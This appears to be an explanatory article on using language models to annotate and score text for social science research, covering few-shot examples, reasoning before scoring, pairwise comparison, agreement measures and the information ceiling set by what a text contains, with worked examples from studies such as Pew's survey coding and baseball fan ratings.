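# Prompt strategies for scoring text with language models: worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and pairwise comparison

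## Scoring text with a language model and judging the result

Annotation means assigning a label or score to a text according to written instructions. Social scientists annotate speeches, social media posts and answers to open survey questions to count and compare what people wrote. Trained students or paid online workers used to do most of this work. Researchers now often give it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which follow instructions in ordinary language and need no training on the specific task. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, uses AI to help sort open-ended survey answers into categories, according to Deane's *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (2026).

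The construct is the property a researcher wants to measure, such as negativity or satisfaction. A codebook defines the construct and gives the rules for labelling it, and the prompt is the text that gives the model those rules. Researchers judge the output by comparing it with reference scores, which are either human labels or ratings that the writers of the texts gave themselves. Changing the prompt can change the output. Researchers have tried adding labelled examples, having the model reason before it answers, and having it compare texts in pairs.

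### From codebook to output

In November 2024, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 American adults what one thing they would like politicians in Washington to know about their own situation. Pew wanted to identify who had made a real attempt to answer. The methodology of *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* gives a codebook with six categories: relevant answers, non-answers, generic praise such as "Very good", gibberish, answers that an AI system probably wrote, and other non sequiturs such as "Pizza". The prompt for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, includes the survey question, a description of each category with sample answers, and an instruction to choose only one category. For example, the invented answer "My rent went up again and my pay did not" describes the respondent's life, so the correct output is "Relevant".

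Two people independently coded 300 answers to test the codebook, and agreed closely. Pew's staff then coded another 900. They ran the prompt on all 1,200, studied the disagreements and revised the prompt, repeating these steps several times. The final version matched the human code for 89% of the answers. That figure is probably a little high for new answers, because Pew used the same 1,200 texts to improve the prompt and to test it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends a held-out test set of labelled texts that researchers keep aside until the prompt is final. Pew also added the "probable AI" category after people had coded the benchmark, and counted those answers as relevant in the check, so the 89% doesn't measure how well GPT-4o spots machine-written answers.

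In other work, Pew has tried AI only for finding evidence and left the labelling to people. Bestvater (2026), in *Can AI Research Tools Help Code Data About Restrictions on Religion?*, describes two trials for a yearly study of 198 countries and territories. Five coders normally spend about four months on the study, mostly searching source documents for evidence on more than 30 codebook questions. In the first trial, between December 2024 and February 2025, Google's NotebookLM searched Pew's standard sources and summarised the relevant evidence for each question. The trial covered all the questions for five countries and selected questions for eight more. In July and August 2025, the team tried Nexis+ AI, which searches licensed news articles, to find evidence without a fixed list of sources. Coders compared the summaries with earlier human coding and checked every citation. Newer versions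 have since replaced both products.

A model can score a text in the same way it assigns a category, but the codebook has to define the numbers. For the rent answer, a researcher might ask how much worry about money it expresses, from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). Asking the model to score one text at a time is called direct or pointwise scoring. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, applied it to 9,961 surveys that baseball fans filled in after a game. OpenAI's GPT models used only each fan's written comments to estimate the rating, from 0 to 10, that the fan had given the whole experience. One fan who wrote "I can't complain about the product on the field" had chosen a 9, and the model estimated 8. The fan's rating is the reference score here, and it draws on far more information than the comment contains. This sets an information ceiling, the best agreement with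 the reference score that any reader of the text alone could reach.

### How the model arrives at a number

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Fang and colleagues compare this to a logistic regression with a very large number of outcomes:

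P(next token = t) = exp(wₜ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and wₜ is a list of learned weights for token t. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at zero the software takes the most probable token. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation, so every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

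The order of an answer matters because a model that writes two sentences about rent and pay before its score computes the score from text that includes those sentences, while anything it writes after the score cannot change it. The sample output format in Fang and colleagues' guide puts the score before the reasoning, so a model that fills in the fields in order writes its score before explaining it. In *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, Törnberg (2024) had GPT-4 label politicians' tweets by party and then asked for its reasons. He advises readers to treat such explanations as rationalisations after the fact.

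The probabilities also contain more information than the number the model prints. Suppose that for the rent answer the model gives a probability of 0.5 to 6, 0.3 to 7 and 0.2 to 8. The most likely answer is 6, although half of the probability lies above it. The probability-weighted score takes all three into account:

0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.7

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, in which the score is the sum of each scale point times its probability, divided by the total probability on the scale. The division is needed because some probability usually goes to tokens that are not scores. If a fifth of it went to opening words such as "The", leaving 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16 for the three numbers, the products would add up to 5.36, and dividing by 0.8 would again give 6.7.

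Obtaining these probabilities takes some care. OpenAI's interface reports them as natural logarithms for each token position. In an example from *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), the score is the fourth token, so its probabilities have to be read from that position. The most likely first token is the word "Score", with a log-probability of about −0.26, or a probability of 0.77, while the digit 3 has a probability of only 0.0006 there. Some models also split 10 into two tokens, which is why Licht and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 9. They ran open models, whose probabilities are fully visible. When they repeated the exercise with GPT-4o, the interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for typically more than 90% of texts at least one scale point was missing from the list. An incomplete list can still be useful. *Judging It, Washing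 It* (2025), which scores companies' climate disclosures, reports that weighting by OpenAI's probabilities separated A-List companies from the others better than the printed score did.

### Four prompts for one text

The table puts the rent answer through four kinds of prompt. All the wordings and outputs are invented.

| Prompt | What the model reads | Possible output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (instructions only) | How much worry about money does this answer express? Reply with a whole number from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). Answer: "My rent went up again and my pay did not." | 6 |
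| Few-shot (instructions and labelled examples) | The same instructions, then: "Just be fair to everyone" = 0. "Groceries cost a bit more lately" = 4. "One more bill and we lose the house" = 10. Then the rent answer. | 7 |
| Chain-of-thought (reasoning before the answer) | The same instructions and the rent answer, then: Explain in a sentence or two how much worry the answer expresses, and after that give the number. | Costs are rising and income is flat, but the writer mentions no hardship yet. 6 |
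| Pairwise comparison | Which answer expresses more worry about money? A: "My rent went up again and my pay did not." B: "Groceries cost a bit more lately." Reply A or B. | A |

Researchers can combine these strategies. Pew's prompt for GPT-4o was few-shot because it included sample answers under every category, and a few-shot prompt can also ask for reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce intermediate reasoning without being asked, may reason under all four strategies, so the distinction between zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompts is less clear for these models. Pairwise comparison gives no number for the rent answer. Researchers need many comparisons and a statistical model, usually Bradley-Terry, to turn the outcomes into one score per text.

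### Measures of agreement

For categories, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts where the model's label equals the reference label. Accuracy is misleading when one category dominates. If 95 of 100 answers are relevant, a model that labels everything "relevant" has an accuracy of 95% but identifies none of the irrelevant answers. Macro F1 reveals this failure. For each category, precision is the share of texts given the label that belong to the category, and recall is the share of texts in the category that received the label. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the categories. This model has an F1 of 0.97 for relevant answers and 0 for irrelevant ones, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

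Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if the same labels were paired at random, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For ordered scores, the disagreement can be the squared distance between the two scores, so a 2 against a 0 counts four times as much as a 2 against a 1. Fang and colleagues work through ten conversations in which students set study goals, each scored from 0 to 2 for how specific the goal is. Their first prompt matched the expert score in three cases and was one point too high in the other seven. The observed disagreement is 0.7 and the expected disagreement is 0.9, which gives an alpha of 0.22. The two people who tested Pew's codebook reached an alpha of 0.85.

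Scores on a longer scale need other measures, because a near miss and a wild one are different things. Spearman correlation replaces scores by ranks and measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each error, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses weigh heavily. Mean signed error is the average of the model's score minus the reference score, and a negative value means the model scores too low. Agreement within one point is the share of texts where the two scores differ by at most 1. Five invented texts show how differently these measures can come out:

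| Text | Reference score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Method A puts the texts in the right order, so its Spearman correlation is 1, but none of its scores is within one point of the correct value. Its RMSE is 3.5 and its mean signed error is −3.4. Method B swaps two pairs of neighbouring texts, which lowers its Spearman correlation to 0.8, but its scores are never off by more than a point and its RMSE is 1.0. Method A is better for picking out the most worried respondents, while Method B is much better for reporting the average level of worry.

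Real models show the same split between ranking and error. Licht and colleagues had two open models score the negativity of campaign advertisements without examples in the prompt. Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B ranked the ads about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.91 and 0.89, but on scores rescaled from 0 to 1, Llama's RMSE was 0.29 and Qwen's was 0.13. Llama's scores clustered on a few values, a pattern known as bunching.

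Mean signed error is worth reading alongside the average size of the error. With a simple prompt, GPT-4.1 matched 36% of the baseball fans' ratings exactly and 67% within one point. Hong and colleagues report that it missed by 1.29 points on average, with a mean signed error of −0.96. These figures imply that about seven-eighths of the total error came from scores that were too low. Errors that lean so heavily in one direction may be correctable, while scattered errors of the same size would not be.

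None of these numbers has a natural pass mark, since people disagree with each other too. For *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024) therefore had a second person code a sample of British survey answers into the same 50 categories as the models. That coder agreed with the original coder 94.7% of the time, and the best model, Claude-1.3, did so 93.9% of the time. Hudde and Taflinger (2026) compared models with student assistants on about 1,400 answers about dating across party lines. *High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria) compares eight models with human annotators on 3,200 survey answers. Agreement between models and people came close to agreement among people only on the simpler tasks.

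### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same answer on a second run or under slightly different wording, and valid if it captures the construct the researcher had in mind. Reliability is easy to get from a language model, but it doesn't guarantee validity. In Törnberg's American data, GPT-4's party labels hardly changed when the instructions changed, with an alpha of 0.982, but only 93.4% were correct. The model must have repeated most of its mistakes under every wording.

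Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From Traces to Measures*, tested reliability and validity separately. They turned questions from established psychological questionnaires into several prompts for each construct, such as how certain the writer of a tweet is of an opinion or how far the opinion rests on moral conviction. The prompts for each construct agreed well with each other, but the scores only partly met the tests of validity, which measure whether scores correlate with the things they should.

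The study-goal example suggests how a model can end up scoring the wrong construct. In one of the seven mismatches, the model justified its high score by calling the goal "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the codebook covered only specificity. An explanation written after the score is weak evidence of what produced the score, but Fang and colleagues acted on it, and repeated revisions of the prompt eventually raised alpha from 0.22 to 0.89. In later analysis, random error usually makes a real relationship look weaker than it is, while systematic error, such as scoring the wrong construct, can produce a wrong conclusion that collecting more texts does not correct.

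The reference scores also contain errors. Simons and colleagues treat human ratings as a second imperfect indicator of the construct, so a model's scores should be related to them but need not match them. In a small test, Licht and colleagues picked pairs of survey answers about immigration that the models and the original human scores ranked in clearly opposite order, and asked four annotators, two of whom had co-written the study, to judge them. In the vast majority of cases, the annotators agreed with the model.

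## The limit set by what the text says

People who write the same words can choose different ratings, so even a perfect reader of their comments would sometimes be wrong. This variation sets the information ceiling, the highest accuracy possible from the text alone. A better prompt can correct how a model reads a comment, but it cannot supply information the writer left out. To judge how much a better prompt could help, a researcher needs to know how much of the remaining error comes from misreading and how much from missing information.

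### The ceiling as a formula

Let X be the text and Y the reference score. A scoring method is a rule f that turns each text into a number f(X), so two people who write the same text get the same number. The mean squared error of any such rule has two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here E[Y | X] is the average reference score of everyone who writes a given text, and Var(Y | X) is the variance of their scores around that average. The first part doesn't contain f, so no model or prompt that uses only the text can reduce the mean squared error below E[Var(Y | X)]. The second part measures how far the method's answers are from those averages, and a better method can reduce it. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) use this formula to explain why hundreds of researchers predicted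 teenagers' school grades poorly even with 12,942 survey variables. They call the first part irreducible error and the second part learning error.

Suppose four fans write "great time" and rate their day 8, 9, 10 and 10. The average is 9.25, and the variance is (1.25² + 0.25² + 0.75² + 0.75²) / 4 ≈ 0.69. Because the comments are identical, a method has to give all four fans the same answer:

| Answer for all four fans | Exact matches | Within one point | Mean squared error |
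|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 9.25 | 0% | 75% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 50% | 75% | 1.25 |

The best possible score depends on the measure. Answering 10 gives the highest possible exact-match rate, 50%. Answering 9 matches only one fan exactly but is within one point of everyone.

Researchers can rarely calculate the ceiling on accuracy for real comments. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) estimates irreducible error with a lookup table, which finds the best single prediction for each distinct input in one part of the data and measures its error on the rest. This requires many cases with the same input. Short sequences of coin flips that people make up repeat often enough, but long survey comments hardly ever do. Researchers can instead measure how well existing methods do, though as Fudenberg and colleagues point out, that gives only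 a lower bound on the achievable accuracy.

### Unreliable reference scores

Some of the variance comes from the rating itself. A fan might choose 9 today and 8 tomorrow without any change of opinion. Classical test theory treats a rating as a true score T plus random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from T. If the error is unrelated to both the true score and the model's score M, then

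corr(M, Y) = corr(M, T) × √reliability

The correlation here is Pearson's, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Since corr(M, T) cannot exceed 1, a reliability of 0.80 caps the expected correlation at √0.80 ≈ 0.89, even for a model that recovers every true score. The information ceiling already includes this loss, because Var(Y | X) includes the random error.

In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, Kjell, Sikström and colleagues (2022) compared predictions from text with such a limit. They asked 608 people to describe the harmony in their lives and their satisfaction with life, and then to fill in a rating scale for each. Predictions from a regression built on BERT, a language model from 2018, correlated at 0.85 with the harmony scores and 0.80 with the satisfaction scores. The scales'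 reliability ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, and the researchers conclude that their predictions approach the theoretical limit.

However, the classical limit is the square root of the reliability, so it is higher than the study assumes. Earlier studies found correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 between repeated tests on the satisfaction scale, which gives a limit of about 0.91 and leaves some room above 0.80. The harmony scale's correlations of 0.71 to 0.77 give a limit between 0.84 and 0.88, which the predictions had already reached. They might even exceed it, because people's mood at the time can affect both what they write and the rating they give afterwards, and the classical formula assumes that such errors are unrelated.

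### Two studies of baseball fans

In April 2026, Andrew Hong, Jason Potteiger and Luis Zapata published two studies of the same baseball surveys. All three work for Dimension Labs, a company that sells text annotation. Fans of five Major League Baseball teams filled in the surveys between March and June 2025. Each fan chose a rating, and the next question repeated the number and asked for the reason. The comments should therefore be unusually informative about the ratings.

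Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, used a plain prompt that told GPT-4.1 to estimate the fan's rating only from evidence in the comment, and to give no rating if there was too little evidence. They ran the prompt three times, and any two runs gave the same score for 87% of the comments, so chance variation in the output explains little of the error.

The second study, *The signal is the ceiling*, added a customised prompt with three steps. If the comment contains an overall verdict, the model should treat that as primary. Otherwise it should weigh the positives and negatives, and it should not penalise a minor complaint heavily when the comment is otherwise very positive. The prompt also required the model to explain its score in a rationale field. It dropped the plain prompt's instructions to use only evidence in the comment and to withhold a rating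 when evidence was thin, so the two prompts differ in several ways.

Both prompts put the rating first in the output. In the plain version, a confidence label and a short summary of the evidence followed. In the customised version, the rationale came next, then the label. Because the rationale came after the rating, it could not change the score, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. They credit the three steps for the improvement. The table gives the results for the 9,961 surveys common to all four runs.

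| Prompt and model | Exact match | Within one point | Average error | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, GPT-4.1 | 36% | 67% | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Customised, GPT-4.1 | 39% | 69% | 1.22 | −0.83 |
| Customised, GPT-5.2 | 32% | 67% | 1.38 | −1.09 |
| Customised, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 61% | 1.51 | −1.18 |

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in either study. The plain prompt ran only on GPT-4.1, so the results don't show whether the customised prompt helped or hurt the other two models.

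Agreement within one point is a weak test here because most fans gave high ratings. By the study's counts, 65% of them chose 8, 9 or 10, so a rule that answered 9 for everybody would be within one point for 65% of the fans. That is only two percentage points below GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt, and it is above GPT-4.1-mini. The benefit of reading the comments is clearer in the other measures. Always answering 9 would miss by 1.96 points on average, compared with 1.29 for the plain prompt. It would also give no ranking of the fans, whereas GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the ratings.

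### Bias and missing information

Hong and colleagues divide the remaining error into two components. The first is a bias in the model, which a prompt can counteract. Language models learn from many reviews, in which negative words usually go with low ratings, so they may score comments with complaints too low. The second is information missing from the comment. A rating reflects the fan's whole experience, including a comfortable seat and years of loyalty to the team, while a comment tends to pick out the incidents worth reporting. One fan described an exciting win and a "VERY unpleasant experience" with a vendor, and chose an 8. The model estimated 4. No prompt can recover how much the incident affected the fan's rating, because that information isn't in the comment.

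The main evidence for this account is that the errors lean one way. With the customised prompt on GPT-4.1, 86% of the errors of two points or more were too low. The study also sorted the comments by whether they contained positive or negative keywords, and agreement within one point varied far more between these groups than between prompts:

| Keywords in the comment | Number of comments | Plain prompt, GPT-4.1 | Customised prompt, GPT-4.1 |
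|---|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 4,239 | 83% | 86% |
| Positive and negative | 767 | 68% | 68% |
| Neither | 4,189 | 55% | 58% |
| Negative only | 801 | 42% | 44% |

If the customised prompt corrected an overreaction to complaints, it should have helped most with comments that mix praise and complaint, which its third step describes. Results for those comments didn't improve. Results improved by three percentage points for comments with only positive keywords, although these contained few complaints to over-penalise. The mixed group is small enough that a gain of a point or two could have been missed, so these results neither support nor refute the explanation.

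A general upward shift in the scores would fit the results at least as well. Among fans who had chosen a 10, agreement within one point rose from 90% to 93%, while among those who had chosen a 1 it fell from 68% to 62%. Far more fans chose 10 than 1, so a prompt that only raised the model's scores would improve the overall figures.

The formula for the ceiling also conflicts with part of the paper's explanation. A method at the ceiling gives E[Y | X] for every text, so its errors average out to zero. A mean signed error of −0.83 is therefore entirely learning error. Fans may well leave the pleasant routine of the day out of their comments, but a reader who knew of this habit would raise every estimate to allow for it. Only the differences between fans who write similar comments can't be recovered from the text. In the first study, fans whose comments GPT-4.1 scored 6 had chosen 7.4 on average,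 and Hong and colleagues note that recalibrating the scores afterwards could correct such a gap.

The published figures give a rough upper bound on the error caused by information missing from the text. The counts of small and large errors imply that the customised prompt's mean squared error on GPT-4.1 was at least 3.5. The fans' ratings had a variance of about 6.6, and the plain prompt's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with them. The best straight-line conversion of those scores would therefore leave a mean squared error of (1 − 0.82²) × 6.6 ≈ 2.2. The converted scores would still depend only on the text, so E[Var(Y | X)] is at most about 2.2. More than a third of the customised prompt's squared error could therefore have been removed without new information, and the true share could be much higher.

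The gap between 86% on positive-only comments and 44% on negative-only ones may come partly from a stronger model bias on negative comments and partly from more varied ratings behind them, so it doesn't measure the ceiling set by the text. Separating these causes would require the spread of ratings among fans who wrote similar things. The paper calls the text the binding constraint because the gap is more than twenty times the difference between the capable configurations, but two prompts and three models from one company are a small sample of what better engineering might achieve.

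The model's confidence labels are useful for finding doubtful scores, but they do not measure the ceiling. In the customised GPT-4.1 run, 75% of the high-confidence scores were within one point, against 45% of the medium-confidence ones. Hong and colleagues interpret the label as a sign of how clearly the text supports a rating. But the label does not depend only on the clarity of the text, because the share of high-confidence labels on the same comments changed with the prompt and the model. On GPT-4.1, it was 59% with the plain prompt and 81% with the customised one. With the customised prompt, it was 47% on GPT-5.2 and 89% on GPT-4.1-mini.

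A later study from the same company, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026), found a different pattern of errors. GPT-4.1 scored customer satisfaction from 1 to 5 in conversations with a consumer-goods company's support service. In 385 chats, its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with the customers' own ratings. The mean signed error was very close to zero, so GPT-4.1 doesn't score too low on every task.

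They then read all 83 chats in which the model was wrong by at least two points. In 23 of the 39 chats that it scored too high, the automated assistant was fluent and polite but hadn't finished what the customer wanted. In 29 of the 44 that it scored too low, the problem remained unsolved, but the customer still gave a rating near the top. The model had also scored the assistant's handling of each chat separately, and in those 29 chats that score was close to the customer's rating. The transcripts may therefore contain information that the model didn't use in its overall score. The researchers haven't tested a prompt that gives more weight to the handling, and such a prompt might do worse on other chats. They also report that the correlation rises to 0.914 without the 83 chats. Removing the largest errors would raise almost any correlation, so 0.914 isn't an estimate of the limit.

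### What human readers can recover

Neither baseball study had people guess the ratings from the comments. Such guesses would independently indicate how much the comments reveal, and studies of related tasks suggest that people would often guess wrong too. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Glazier, Boydstun and Feezell (2021) in which survey respondents sorted their own answers into categories and trained coders sorted the same answers. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like Krippendorff's alpha, of only 0.46.

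Emotions are also hard to recover from text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their posts expressed, or marked it as neutral. Six other people labelled each post, three of whom shared the writer's age group, gender and race. Measured against the writers' own labels, the majority vote of these similar readers had a macro F1 of 0.32, and that of the less similar readers had 0.28. The majority vote of the five language models tested, all from 2023 and 2024 and including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 0.40.

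Many of the posts that readers got wrong had few emotional cues. One author introduced a pet dove by name and species and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism. Other posts came from Reddit discussions and were harder to understand without the rest of the conversation. Some authors labelled a post neutral although its wording was emotional, so the reference labels may account for part of the disagreement.

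Readers can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the writer. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) describes an experiment in which one person wrote "I put together a funeral service for my Aunt". Most readers took the event to be sad, but the writer had felt proud. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports that, for social media posts with text and images, readers' descriptions of the event behind a post were more similar to each other than to the author's, and their emotion labels showed a similar gap. High agreement between human coders is therefore weak evidence that a text contains what a researcher wants to know about its author.

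A text can also contain enough information for more accurate scores than people give it. In the study by Li and colleagues, the language models were more accurate than both groups of readers, so the posts must have contained information that the readers missed. Models can do better than a typical expert on other tasks too. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, a panel of three models rated 80 summaries. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.87 with those of the experts as a group, while a single expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the average of the other experts.

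### What each strategy could change

Hong and colleagues did not test labelled examples, reasoning before the score or pairwise comparison. They predict that such strategies will improve scores within the limits of the text but will not raise the ceiling, and they call this prediction testable. By definition, the strategies cannot raise the ceiling, because they change f, while E[Var(Y | X)] depends only on the texts and the reference scores. But experiments can test how much learning error each strategy removes.

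Labelled examples can teach a model how texts map to scores. For example, a comment that complains about parking, shown with its rating of 9, indicates that fans forgive such problems. With enough examples, a model could learn that people who write "great time" usually choose 9 or 10, but not which of the four fans chose the 8.

Reasoning before scoring can change how a model weighs the evidence in a comment. One fan who had chosen a 10 wrote "A 10 but rating this exact game a 2", and GPT-4.1 estimated 2. Hong and colleagues present this as a case where the comment and the rating measure different things. But the comment contains the correct number, and a model that first worked out which number answered the survey question might have found it.

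In pairwise comparison, the model chooses between two texts instead of scoring each one, so bunched scores matter less. Its choice between two fans who both wrote "great time" would still be arbitrary, because the text gives it no basis for ranking them.

Only new inputs change X. Suppose the two fans who chose 10 had seen their team win, and the other two had seen it lose. A method given the result could answer 10 for the first pair and 8.5 for the second, and the lowest possible mean squared error would fall from 0.69 to 0.125. Hong and colleagues suggest adding the result of the game and how close it was, but have not tried it. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues more generally that error researchers call irreducible can shrink when they add inputs or measure the existing ones better.

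Additional inputs have helped in some studies and made little difference in others. Kjell and colleagues asked people to describe their satisfaction with life both in a text and in a list of single words. Adding the words to the text raised the correlation with the satisfaction scale from 0.74 to 0.80. Li and colleagues added each writer's age, gender and race to the prompt, but the models' agreement with the writers hardly changed.

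A writer's earlier ratings may be a more useful input, because people differ in how they use a scale. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) used a small Japanese version of Llama 3.1 to estimate the happiness of 11 employees, from 0 to 10, from their work diaries. For ten of them, the correlation between the estimates and the employee's own ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.81. For the eleventh it was undefined, because that person had chosen 8 in all 18 entries. The model's estimates for those entries varied with the text, although the person's first few ratings would have been enough to guess the rest.

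## Adding labelled examples to the prompt

The labelled examples in a few-shot prompt can reduce learning error by showing how to apply the codebook and how the people who assigned the reference scores use the scale. How much they help depends on what the instructions don't specify. In some tests, a handful of examples removed more than half of the errors, but in others they made no difference or caused new errors.

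### How examples change the output

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from its prompt. The model reads the instructions, the examples and the target text as one sequence of tokens. In the formula for next-token probabilities, the examples change h, which represents the text so far, but not the learned weights. If texts similar to the target are labelled "Relevant" in the prompt, "Relevant" usually becomes more probable as the next label. The examples don't affect later requests, so the software has to send them each time. Fine-tuning uses labelled texts to change the weights permanently.

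According to *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether a language model performs something like a training step internally when it is given labelled examples. The study gave the same ten examples to three language models, including GPT-4o-mini, and to two simple classifiers, one of which copies the labels of the most similar examples. The more relevant the examples were to the target text, the more closely the language models' answers matched those of the classifiers.

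Examples can convey the set of labels, the output format, the boundaries between categories and the use of the scale. In an extreme case, they are the only source of this information. The prompts in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) pair "kludom trolom blidom" with the label "quil" and "tratak grodak gridak" with "zorp". Further examples make it clear that words ending in -om get "quil" and words ending in -ak get "zorp". In annotation, the instructions normally give the labels and the format already, so examples matter mainly for boundaries and the scale.

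For example, suppose the codebook asks how much worry about money an answer expresses, from 0 to 10, and a respondent writes "My sister is about to lose her house". This case is borderline because the codebook doesn't say whether worry about other people counts. The scores below are invented.

| Example in the prompt | What it adds | Possible score for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 8 |
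| "Just be fair to everyone" = 0 | Answers that don't mention money get 0 | 8 |
| "Groceries cost a bit more lately" = 4 | Mild complaints already reach 4, so severe ones belong near the top | 9 |
| "My neighbour can't afford her medicine" = 0 | Worry about other people doesn't count | 0 |

To check that the last example works by showing the model where the boundary is, a researcher can keep its text and change its score to 8. The format and the set of possible scores stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the link between that text and its score. The example also fits more than one rule, so the model might conclude that medical costs don't count. Adding the example "I can't afford my medicine" = 8 rules that out. So does adding the sentence "Count only worry about the writer's own money" to the codebook, where other researchers can read it too.

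### How many examples, and which ones

Most of the benefit tends to come from the first few examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which assesses whether models can stand in for human annotators, tested zero to fifteen random examples on five datasets. In most cases, the result changed little after three to five examples. One dataset was more sensitive to the number of examples, and on another, two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen.

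A prompt for scoring text on a scale can include one labelled example per scale point. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, did this with five open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.7-Flash, which rated the reading level of English and Slovenian texts on scales with 3 to 13 levels. One example per level improved the ratings substantially, and a second and third added little. On the longest scale, three examples per level put 39 documents into every prompt.

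Examples similar to the target text can be much more useful than random ones. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, searched a pool of labelled political texts for those closest to each target. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. With the codebook alone, its weighted F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by their number of texts) was 0.55. Adding the 20 nearest examples raised it to 0.77, while adding the two nearest from every category raised it to 0.72. On 49 policy categories, eight nearest examples raised the model's weighted F1 from 0.40 to 0.55. On eight types of protest, the gain was only 0.02, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B did slightly worse with examples than without. Random examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons.

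However, most of that gain did not require a language model. Mishra and colleagues also tested a rule that gives each text the most common label among its retrieved examples. On the two tasks with large gains, this rule recovered 74–93% of the improvement. A researcher with thousands of labelled texts to search should therefore test such a rule before paying for a language model.

Choosing similar examples for each text doesn't always work better than using a fixed set. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on identifying the informative words in the speech of people with a language disorder. Adding examples raised F1 from between 0.39 and 0.62 to about 0.8 for all three models, and one fixed set worked as well as a set chosen for each passage.

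Borderline examples are attractive because they address the cases that a codebook leaves open, but the evidence for them is mixed. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, used 263 comments in which students explained whether a piece of code was vulnerable. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max marked nine features, such as whether the comment named a variable. The prompt grew in stages, and Cohen's kappa is the average over the four models:

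| Prompt | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Names of the nine features | 0.37 |
| Plus definitions, with an example for each | 0.42 |
| Plus other coders' labels on other comments | 0.35 |
| Plus pairs of similar comments with opposite labels, explained | 0.42 |

In one pair, "inv and debug" counted as naming variables, while the "C" in "not that experienced with C" did not. The explained pairs only made up for the loss at the previous stage. Some of that recovery may have come from an easier test, since the final stage excluded comments on which the human coders had disagreed. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. With the final prompt, Qwen3-Max reached 0.61 and GPT-5 only 0.26. The models had to fill in whole spreadsheets, and when GPT-5 was shown the other coders' labels, it marked a variable name in every comment. Part of its failure may therefore be due to the format.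 The study predates the flagship models of late 2026.

The balance and order of the labels also matter. Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott (2025), in *How to train your stochastic parrot*, gave their model two positive, two neutral and two negative tweets to avoid biasing it toward one label. They cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end. Mishra and colleagues kept the order fixed when they changed the labels, so their results don't show how order affects newer models. Researchers can easily check for an order effect by shuffling the examples and scoring a sample again.

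### Letting software choose the examples

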